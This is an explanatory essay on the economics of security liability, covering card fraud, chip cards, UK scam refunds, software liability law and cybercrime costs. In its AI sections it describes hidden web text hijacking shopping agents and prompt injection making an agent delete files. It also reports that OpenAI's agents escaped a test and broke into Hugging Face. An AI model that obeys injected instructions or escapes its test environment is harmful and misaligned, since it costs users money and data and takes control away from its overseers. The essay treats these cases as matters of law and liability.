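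In 1980 a New York court believed a Citibank customer who said she had not made a withdrawal, even though the bank's experts said she must have. The Federal Reserve then adopted a rule that put the burden of proof in such disputes on American banks. Anderson reported in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that customers' false claims cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year, and that the rule encouraged banks to invest in encryption and cameras.

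British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a relative had robbed them. A later journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail* described a teenage girl who pleaded guilty in 1985 to stealing £40 from her father, before it emerged that the bank had made a clerical error. The banks' denials also made it easy for their own staff to steal. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees could expect about two thefts of cards and PINs by staff every working day. The stolen money usually came out of machines near the victim's home, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless. Branches sent complainants away and nobody kept central records, so the banks could not see the pattern. The journal version concluded that an operator has little short-term incentive to improve security if its customers carry the risk.

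The best evidence of British complacency is the official estimate of the banks' error rate. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two withdrawals a day out of three million. A lawsuit by hundreds of customers then pushed the official estimate up in stages to one in 34,000, or about 88 a day. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000.

The evidence that liability made American banks more careful is weaker. Anderson was working as an expert for the customers in that lawsuit, relied heavily on interviews and victims' statements, and did not give comparable fraud figures for the two countries. American banks were not consistently careful. At least 1,000 of them processed their own transactions, but only 300 of these had bought the recommended device for protecting PINs by late 1990. Anderson (2012) recalled in *Security Economics* that American banks' lower spending on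 security had puzzled him until Hal Varian suggested in 2000, years after the research, that legal protection had made British banks careless.

### How a chip defeats copying

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase. A thief who reads the data with a hidden device can copy it onto a blank card, and a terminal can't distinguish the copy from the original.

The chip in a payment card contains a secret key that the bank also has and that the chip never transmits. At each purchase, the terminal sends the chip the amount, the date and a random number. The chip uses these, a counter and its key to compute a code, which the bank checks by doing the same calculation. A thief who records the code can't use it again, because the next purchase needs a different one.

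This left two openings for criminals. Chip cards still had a stripe, which a thief could copy and use in any shop that had not upgraded. Online shops asked only for details printed on the card, which the chip did not protect.

### The liability shift of October 2015

French banks were already replacing magnetic stripes with chips in the early 1990s, but American shops still hardly used chips twenty years later. The bank that issued a card usually paid for counterfeit fraud in shops, so a shop that bought a chip terminal would have spent its own money to reduce the bank's losses.

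On 1 October 2015 the card networks moved the cost of counterfeit fraud to whichever side had not adopted chips. Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* explains that the merchant would generally pay if someone used a counterfeit of a chip card at a stripe-only terminal. If the merchant had a chip terminal but the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank would pay.

A hypothetical clothes shop takes $500,000 a year in card payments and needs one terminal, which costs $1,000. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) puts in-person card fraud at $12.17 per $10,000 of payments in 2015. About four-fifths of that was counterfeit, so the shop could expect roughly $500 of counterfeit fraud a year. Before the shift, the terminal would have saved the shop nothing. Afterwards, it could save up to $500 a year and pay for itself in two years. A café with sales of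 $100,000 would need ten years, so it could reasonably wait.

But waiting becomes more expensive as other shops upgrade, because criminals with copied cards have to use them in the shops that haven't. If this multiplied the café's expected losses by five, its terminal would also pay for itself in two years. Shops that upgraded late had more to lose, whereas early adopters of DNSSEC gained almost nothing until others joined them.

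The networks could also adjust the rule quickly. From July 2016, Visa no longer let banks pass on to merchants the counterfeit losses from purchases under $25, because these claims caused merchants a lot of work for little money. According to The Fraud Practice's *Visa and American Express Temporarily Ease EMV Chargeback Liability for Merchants*, Visa expected this change and a limit on claims per card to remove 40% of the claims against merchants but only 15% of the losses. The change removed much of the reason for a café, which sells mostly small items, to upgrade to chip terminals.

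The number of American shops accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019, according to Visa (2019). Counterfeit losses in March 2019 were 87% lower than in September 2015 at merchants that had upgraded, and 62% lower across all merchants. The 87% figure probably overstates the effect of chips, because some criminals moved to shops that hadn't upgraded, but the 62% figure includes those shops. The theft of about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013 had already pushed the industry towards chips, so the liability shift doesn't fully explain their spread. The shift did give shops their first financial reason to buy chip terminals.

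### Fraud moved online

The first full year after the shift looks much less impressive when online and other remote purchases are included. These are Gerdes and colleagues' figures:

| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
| Fraud per $10,000 of card payments | $13.55 | $13.46 |

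Remote fraud would have grown anyway, because people were shopping online more. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* found that the number of remote debit card payments rose by 17.8% a year between 2009 and 2019. If remote fraud had grown at the same pace, it would have reached about $4.0 billion in 2016. The actual figure was $0.56 billion higher, and that excess is nearly three-quarters of the $0.77 billion fall in shop fraud. This rough estimate suggests that most of the fraud prevented in shops during that first year moved to remote payments.

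Fraud losses on debit cards from large American issuers rose from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023. Remote fraud made up 54.3% of the 2023 losses and counterfeit cards 17.5%. Issuers' share of the losses fell from 59.8% to 28.3%, while merchants' rose to 49.9% and cardholders' rose from under 2% to 21.8%. Merchants bear most remote fraud losses. They can often shift that liability to the bank by asking it to verify the customer, but many American merchants have avoided this because the extra step loses sales.

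The liability shift also did nothing to promote protections it didn't cover, such as PINs. A PIN helps when a thief has the real card, but Visa's rule applied only to counterfeits, and most American banks issued chip credit cards that didn't require a PIN. In 2015, in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN had $3.99 of fraud per $10,000, compared with $12.78 for in-person payments without one.

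### Britain's refunds for scam victims

Neither chips nor PINs can stop a fraud in which victims send the money themselves. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal persuades someone to make a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as the bank's security staff. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most of these victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable.

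The sending and receiving banks each pay half. Receiving banks had generally paid nothing before, although they held the accounts that criminals used to collect the money.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, found that losses were about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Victims recovered 65% of the money lost, up from 54%. The regulator says that firms now refund 97% of claims that fall within the rule. The 65% figure is lower mainly because the rule excludes some payments, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Victims received £173 million in the first year, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*.

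The rule applied to all banks at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected group for comparison. It therefore checked whether the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, reduced that rate by 52% to 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest reduction was 23%, and some firms had none. This suggests that firms responded to the new cost, though unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway.

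There is little sign of the recklessness that some critics had expected once customers could get refunds. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution, and only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed.

A more serious problem is that the rule may have pushed scammers towards transfers abroad, which it doesn't cover. Losses from those scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Firms also spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and paperwork. If the rule caused the whole rise in these losses abroad, Frontier Economics estimates that the rule's net effect was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. It still considers a gain more likely, because scams would probably have increased without the rule.

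The newest figures are worse. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised scam losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. The figures come from the industry body UK Finance, which counts a scam when the bank closes the claim. Investment scams can take 18 months to surface, so some of the scams counted in 2026 probably began before the rule took effect in October 2024. But 18 months before the start of 2026 is only three months before that date, so scams that began before the rule can't explain rising losses for much longer.

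### Why liability worked against counterfeit cards

Counterfeit fraud was unusually well suited to a liability rule. Losses were easy to count because each disputed purchase had a date and a price. The fraud involved few parties, so the networks could assign the loss to either the issuer or the merchant's side. Shops could buy a known remedy for about $1,000. Visa and Mastercard could also enforce the rule through their contracts, by taking the money back from the merchant's bank without going to court.

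Other frauds lack some of these conditions. British cash machine customers bore the losses but could do nothing about dishonest bank staff, so making them pay did not improve security. Online merchants can act against fraud, but doing so loses them sales. British banks can delay suspicious transfers and close criminals' accounts, but two-thirds of authorised scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). The refund rule doesn't make those platforms pay, just as software makers have rarely had to pay for faulty code.

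### When an AI agent does the shopping

If an agent buys something its user didn't want, the user and the bank may have the same argument as over a phantom withdrawal. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 partner companies, creates signed records of what the user agreed to. Suppose someone asks an agent to find running shoes for under $120:

1. The shop lists the shoes, the price and the terms in a digital cart and signs it.
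2. The user's device displays the cart. If the user approves, the device signs it with a key that the agent can't use.
3. The card network and the bank receive a record saying that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Users who want the agent to buy without asking again can sign limits in advance, such as the product, the highest price and an expiry date.

Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, also restrict the card itself. The network gives the agent a token to use in place of the card number. The token works only for that agent and within the user's limits, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can spend up to the limit but can't empty the account.

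Google's protocol provides evidence for disputes but leaves the card networks and the law to decide who pays. Existing card rules suggest these answers, though none of them is settled:

| What happens | What the record shows | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| A thief makes a purchase with a stolen card through another agent | The user never approved it | The bank or the merchant, as with other stolen cards |
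| The agent misreads the request and pays $200 | The purchase broke the user's limit | Someone other than the user |
| Hidden text on a web page steers the agent to overpriced shoes, and the user approves the cart | The user agreed to those shoes at that price | The user, unless the shop misdescribed them |
| The same hidden text works while the user is away, and the agent pays $118 | The purchase was within the limits | Unclear, but quite possibly the user |

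American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a payment isn't unauthorised if the cardholder gave the person who made it authority to use the card. A bank could argue that a deceived agent still had its user's authority, and cite the signed limits as proof. British banks similarly relied on their records when they insisted that a phantom withdrawal must be the customer's fault. Financial Cryptography (2014) argued that payment protocols should be designed to support dispute resolution as well as produce evidence, which includes deciding who judges a dispute and who has to prove what.

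Agent purchases share some of the conditions that helped against counterfeit cards. Losses can be measured in money, and card networks can enforce rules through their contracts. However, an agent's developer is not normally a party to the card payment, and may bear none of the loss unless the networks' contracts include developers. Developers also can't buy a reliable fix for prompt injection the way shops could buy a terminal. If developers had to pay for their agents' mistakes, they would probably lower spending limits and ask users to confirm more purchases, which would make attacks less profitable but also make agents less useful.

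Attackers could respond by steering agents towards payments that are harder to reverse. Google's protocol also supports stablecoins, digital currencies tied to ordinary money, which have no built-in equivalent of a card refund. Card rules would help even less if an attacker tricked an agent into forwarding its user's private e-mail, because there would be no payment to reverse.

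## Faulty software: decades without liability, and the laws now arriving

Card networks used their contracts to make careless shops and banks pay for fraud, but software companies have mostly used theirs to avoid liability. For decades a company could sell a program with serious security flaws and owe its customers little more than a refund. European law is now changing this, and courts and regulators in Europe and North America have begun to ask who is responsible for what AI agents do.

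### Why software makers seldom paid

The first obstacle for a customer who wants to sue is usually the licence. Most licences provide the program "as is" and limit compensation to the purchase price, and American courts have generally enforced such terms. In 1993 M. A. Mortenson, a construction company, prepared a bid with a program from Timberline Software, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. Timberline had known about the bug for months, but its licence limited compensation to the price of the program, and in 2000 Washington State's supreme court upheld that limit. The bug was unrelated to security, but the same clause would have covered a security flaw.

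People who never agreed to a licence face a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. Someone who has no contract with a company generally can't recover a financial loss from it unless they also suffered an injury or damage to their property. Suppose a flaw in a shop's software lets criminals copy card numbers, and a bank spends $2 million replacing the cards. The bank has no contract with the software company, and nobody is injured and no property is damaged, so the bank will probably have to bear the cost.

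Neither obstacle is absolute. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines sued the company over losses it put at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability at a tiny fraction of that. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, and courts often refuse to apply a contractual cap to gross negligence.

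Proving cause is also difficult. If a criminal opens a credit card in your name, your details could have come from any of several companies that lost them. Even when the company is known, several parties may have contributed to the breach. In 2017 attackers stole data on about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau, through a flaw in a free program called Apache Struts. The volunteers behind Struts had published a fix two months earlier, but Equifax hadn't installed it. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million for its carelessness with the data, although the flaw was in someone else's program.

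### The market for lemons

Customers could in principle have paid more for secure software and driven careless companies out of business. The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) why this fails when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, and Anderson's 2001 paper applied the idea to security.

Suppose half the password managers on sale are secure. Buyers would pay $100 for a secure one and $40 for an insecure one, but they can't tell them apart, so they offer the average, $70. Secure ones cost $80 to make, so their makers lose money and stop selling them, even though buyers would pay $100 if they could tell which ones were secure. Only insecure ones are left, and the price falls to $40.

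Seals of approval don't necessarily help. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a seal from the privacy company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without one. TRUSTe checked little before it gave out seals, and the seals were most useful to sites that people had reason to distrust.

The worms of 2001 to 2003 eased this problem for a while, because everyone could see that Microsoft's products had failed. Thieves usually work quietly, so customers learn much less from a theft unless someone is required to tell them about it.

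### Breach notification, the FTC and insurance

In July 2003 California began to require companies to tell residents when someone had obtained their unencrypted personal data. By 2018 every American state had a similar law. The warnings let people watch their accounts, and companies dislike the embarrassment of sending them to large numbers of people, but these laws don't make anyone pay compensation.

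The states adopted their laws in different years, so researchers could test the laws' effect by comparing states. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft reports that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) between 2002 and 2009. It compared the change in reported identity theft in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had none. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of nationwide trends.

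The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an estimated 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the reduction in all identity theft would be roughly 2%. The true effect could be larger, because a company with customers in many states would probably improve security for all of them, including customers in the comparison states. Many victims also never report the theft or find out how it happened. Still, the evidence is unusually good for this field, and it suggests that a cheap rule had a small benefit.

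The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, which include promising security and not providing it. ASUS had advertised its home routers as secure, but attackers had gained access to storage devices belonging to more than 12,900 customers. In a 2016 settlement with the FTC, ASUS agreed to have outsiders audit its security programme for 20 years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2018 an appeals court threw out one such order because it required a medical laboratory to have "reasonable" security without saying what that meant.

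The FTC reached its fiftieth data-security settlement in January 2014, about twelve years after its first. That is around four a year, so most careless companies could expect the FTC never to contact them.

Many economists had higher hopes for insurance, because an insurer that pays for break-ins should charge careless customers more, much as fire insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. Romanosky and three colleagues read cyber insurers' filings with American state regulators and reported in 2019 that the insurers set prices in very different ways. Some relied mainly on a customer's size, and some had so little data that they looked at what competitors charged. RUSI, a British research institute, concluded in 2021 that insurance had so far done little to improve customers' security.

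Ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, then caused insurers heavy losses on cyber policies. The broker Marsh found that American prices for these policies were 130% higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers began to turn away companies that lacked basic protections, such as a second login step in addition to a password. This probably improved security at many companies, but insurers became this strict only after the losses. Prices began to fall again in 2023, when competition for customers returned. Insurance can also help attackers, because a victim whose insurer covers the ransom has less reason to refuse to pay.

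### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of selling "products with digital elements" in the EU. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs among them. From 11 December 2027, products must ship with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

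The cameras that Mirai infected would have broken several of these rules. But the main rules apply to products already on the market before December 2027 only if the maker substantially changes them, so the rules won't do much about cameras people already own.

The reporting duties do cover older products, and they started on 11 September 2026. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines. After a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security, it has 24 hours to send a warning and 72 hours to send a first assessment. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the first assessment. The reports go to ENISA and the national response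 centres.

The website for these reports was still unavailable on 3 September (Brombach, 2026, *CRA Reporting*) but was running by 14 September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). It is too early to say whether the reports prevent attacks.

The Act exempts people who publish free software without a commercial purpose. "Stewards", such as foundations that support open-source projects, have lighter duties and face no fines. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Cars, aircraft and medical devices have their own rules. The Act also mostly excludes online services that run entirely on a company's servers, unless a product can't work without them.

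### The revised Product Liability Directive

Regulators enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, while the revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people sue. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must write it into their own laws by that date. Lawyers had disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud.

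A claimant has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. No licence can exclude this liability. A manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a security update, and it doesn't owe less because a hacker exploited the defect. If the technology makes the defect or its link to the harm excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence.

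The directive therefore deals with disclaimers and makes cause easier to prove, but it leaves most financial losses where they were. Suppose criminals exploit a flaw in a home-control app:

| What the criminals do | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Overheat a boiler and cause a fire in the owner's home | Yes, for the damage |
| Delete the owner's family photos | Yes, for the cost of restoring them |
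| Use a stolen password to empty the owner's bank account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Delete a company's customer records | No, because companies can't claim |

Most of the damage described so far, from Slammer's congestion to false invoices, would belong in the last two rows. The victims may still have claims under national law or a contract, but those claims face the same difficulties as before. Free software that its authors supply outside a commercial activity is also exempt here, but a company that builds such software into its product is liable for the result.

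### The case against software liability

Open-source developers opposed the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act. Much commercial software depends on free components that volunteers maintain, such as Log4j, a small tool for recording events, whose 2021 flaw exposed systems all over the internet. Someone who earns nothing from a program can't pay for insurance or lawyers, and might stop publishing. A group of open-source foundations warned EU lawmakers of this in April 2023, and the final text included the exemption for non-commercial authors and the lighter rules for stewards. These provisions answer most of the objection, but it remains unclear how the Act will treat some developers in between, such as a volunteer who sells technical support.

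Liability could also slow innovation and favour large companies, which can spread legal costs over millions of customers. Since nobody knows how to write complicated software without flaws, even careful firms might have to pay. Supporters of liability often reply that the law should require only reasonable precautions. The US government's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed this, with legal protection for companies that followed recognised secure methods, but Congress had not passed such a law when the administration changed in January 2025. The objection is stronger against the EU's directive, under which a careful manufacturer can still be liable for a defect.

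Critics also say that the attacker causes the harm, which is true, but police rarely catch attackers who live abroad. The liability shift for counterfeit cards worked even though shops didn't make the cards, because a shop could block them with a $1,000 terminal. The critics' argument is stronger when the software maker had no affordable way to prevent the attack, or when the customer ignored a fix, as Equifax did.

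### When an agent causes the harm

An AI agent can't be sued or own money, so a victim has to sue the developer, the company that uses the agent or the person who gave it the task. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount, and the customer took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay the customer several hundred dollars.

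A California law made a similar principle explicit from January 2026. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but can still dispute the cause in other ways. For example, if a prompt injection leads an agent to delete a customer's files, the developer can't blame the agent, but could still blame the attacker, or the customer for giving the agent too much access.

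American courts haven't settled whether an AI system is a product. This matters because, under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been negligent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a boy's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over defects in a chatbot app rather than the ideas it expressed (George Mason University, 2026). The companies agreed to settle before a trial. Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, also includes strict liability claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). These cases concern what chatbots told people, so they may not decide who pays when an attacker hijacks an agent.

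Europe's new directive treats an AI agent as a product, but a court would still have to decide whether an agent that obeys hidden instructions is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A developer could argue that nobody should expect an agent to resist every prompt injection, since none does. The developer would have more trouble using the defence for defects that science could not yet have discovered, because developers have known about prompt injection for years. That defence doesn't cover a known defect just because it has no complete fix.

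### Lawsuits over the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face has not sued, but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the non-profit had to show an injury of its own, so it cited dozens of hours its staff had spent briefing people about the incident. It is seeking a court order against unauthorised access, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

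California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) comes close to the economist's argument about externalities: "The public should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

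Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count far more violations if it went by the number of people the company had misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and change how it operates, which could cost it much more.

### Questions from the FTC and the European Commission

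The FTC is using the same powers against AI companies that it used against ASUS. It confirmed an investigation on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation agreement at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC is considering a deception case, in which it would compare the companies' promises with their practices. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It has not accused either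 company of breaking the law.

In Europe the dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The European Commission's AI Office has asked both companies about the break-ins, including whether they run models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their yearly sales under the Act. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests.

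Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes from a test. But an anonymous Commission official said that although the Commission won't police tests, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both views from Euronews, along with the Commission's comparison to a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

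Both sides can find support in the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The Commission has a better argument in the rules for the most powerful models. These require developers to assess and reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its use, which suggests that the Act covers some conduct before release. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers, and formal proceedings could begin that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

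The Cyber Resilience Act is unlikely to fill the gap. Brombach explains that a company must report an incident inside its development systems only if the incident could compromise products that customers use. The Act also defines an exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has abused, and it isn't obvious that an agent trying to pass its developer's test counts as a malicious actor.

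### Insurers' exclusions for AI

These uncertainties have led some insurers to seek ways to limit their coverage of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One worry is that a single flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once, much as one faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

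An exclusion gives a company a reason to be careful, because it will have to pay for its own agents' mistakes. But it also leaves no insurer to inspect those agents and refuse to cover the unsafe ones, as insurers did with companies that had weak logins. A few specialists are trying to do this for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover for AI failures through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and assesses each system before insuring it. Insurers of agents have very few claims from which to learn which protections matter, whereas ransomware insurers had several years of expensive ones.

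## How secure the internet is in 2026: losses, hidden flaws and AI bug-finding

Victims reported $20.9 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2025, 26% more than in 2024 and about five times as much as in 2020. Although certificates, Windows and payment cards had become harder to attack by then, losses this large suggest that the internet as a whole had not become secure. Most of the losses, however, came from criminals deceiving people rather than hacking computers.

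### More fraud, less hacking

Fraud accounted for about 85% of the total. Investment fraud cost victims $8.6 billion, much of it through fake cryptocurrency platforms that showed them invented profits. The FBI classes five crimes as cyber threats: data breaches, ransomware, other malware, botnets and the hijacking of phone numbers. Together they caused $518 million in losses, or 2.5% of the total. The division between fraud and cyber threats isn't clean, because when a criminal steals a mailbox password and sends a false invoice from the account, the FBI counts the loss as e-mail fraud.

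A crime survey in England and Wales, based on interviews with a random sample of residents about crimes they have experienced, shows a similar pattern without relying on complaints. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, reports that fraud has increased since the year to March 2017, when comparable figures begin, while computer misuse has generally declined. Computer misuse, which includes viruses and unauthorised access to personal information, fell 61% over that period, to about 686,000 estimated incidents in the year to September 2025. The survey leaves out businesses, which are the main targets of ransomware.

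Increased online activity explains little of the fivefold rise in losses, since American online shopping grew by only about half between 2020 and 2025. Card fraud looks better when compared with sales. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) found that payment fraud had doubled in seven years, and Schneier's *The Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) relayed the explanation that card sales had grown even more. However, the fraud rate on American debit cards more than doubled between 2011 and 2023.

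### What cybercrime costs each person

Both posts describe *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), by Ross Anderson and eight colleagues, which repeated a study from 2012. Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for the first study because people suspected that earlier estimates were hype. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, the 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, examined each type of crime separately for three kinds of cost. Direct costs are the victims' losses. Indirect costs include the business that shops and banks lose when people are afraid to go online. Defence costs include antivirus software, fraud departments and police.

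Clayton (2020), one of the researchers, gave these rough costs per person from the 2012 study and said the 2019 results were much the same:

| Type of cost | Amount per person |
|---|---|
| Tax and benefit fraud | Hundreds of dollars |
| Fraud that moved online, such as bank fraud | Tens of dollars |
| Crimes that exist only because of computers | About 10 cents |
| Defence | About $100 |

The first study's best-known example is a botnet that sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. It earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on blocking spam. In both studies, the researchers concluded that societies should spend less on preventing cybercrime and more on responding to it, especially on catching the people who run botnets and other services for criminals. But comparing losses with spending can't show by itself that prevention gets too much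 money, because the spending may be part of why losses are low.

The 2019 study also found that about half of all property crime, by number and by value, happened online. Some of the rise in online fraud probably replaced burglary and other theft, which makes it a little less alarming.

### Why loss estimates can be wildly wrong

Many larger estimates come from surveys that ask people how much they lost. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) why these are unreliable. Researchers multiply the average answer by the population, so in a survey of 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. If one person claims to have lost $50,000, this adds $10 billion to the national estimate, and normally nobody checks whether the claim is true. Mistakes don't cancel out either, because nobody can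 report a loss below zero. Florêncio and Herley found that in most surveys one or two answers produced more than half of the estimate.

The FBI's total avoids this problem because it only adds up complaints. But an unknown number of victims never file one (CyberScoop, 2026), so the total would rise if more of them did, even if crime didn't. The British survey is more reliable than either because it counts incidents, so a respondent who exaggerates a loss still adds only one fraud.

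### Ransomware

The FBI's figures are especially poor for ransomware. It received 3,611 complaints in 2025, with losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each. Reported losses from lottery and inheritance scams were six times as high. But the ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs. Some victims give no amount, and the total excludes cases reported to local FBI offices. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted about $814 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023.

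Ransomware took a long time to become profitable. In 1989 a program on floppy disks locked victims' files and displayed instructions to mail $189 to a post office box in Panama. It made little money, and police caught the suspected author. Collecting payment was the hard part, as it later was for spammers, who depended on a handful of banks. Cryptocurrency removed this difficulty. The FBI, discussing fraud in general, said criminals like cryptocurrency because payments are fast, irreversible and easy to send across borders (ABC News' *Americans lost $5.6 billion last year in cryptocurrency fraud scams* (2024)). Ransomware gangs also don't need to find a buyer for the files, because the victim wants them back more than anyone else wants them.

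Attackers also benefited from specialising. One group breaks into a company and passes the access to another, which encrypts the files. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that, in cases handled by Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from over 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A company that treats the first alarm as minor may therefore face a ransomware gang before anyone has investigated the alarm.

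The usual remedy for ransomware is to restore the files from a backup. Gangs have responded by deleting backups and attacking the systems companies would use to rebuild. Mandiant saw this from the groups behind Akira and Qilin, the two kinds of ransomware victims most often reported to the FBI in 2025.

### Odlyzko's case for tolerating insecurity

Odlyzko's "Cybersecurity is not very important" (2019) is consistent with society carrying on despite large losses. In the abstract, which Schneier reprinted, he observed that the giant digital catastrophes experts kept warning about had not happened, and that the world was doing well. He inferred that security can't have mattered very much. In his account, people adapted methods from the physical world, such as audits, insurance and police work, and these "chewing gum and baling wire" repairs were good enough.

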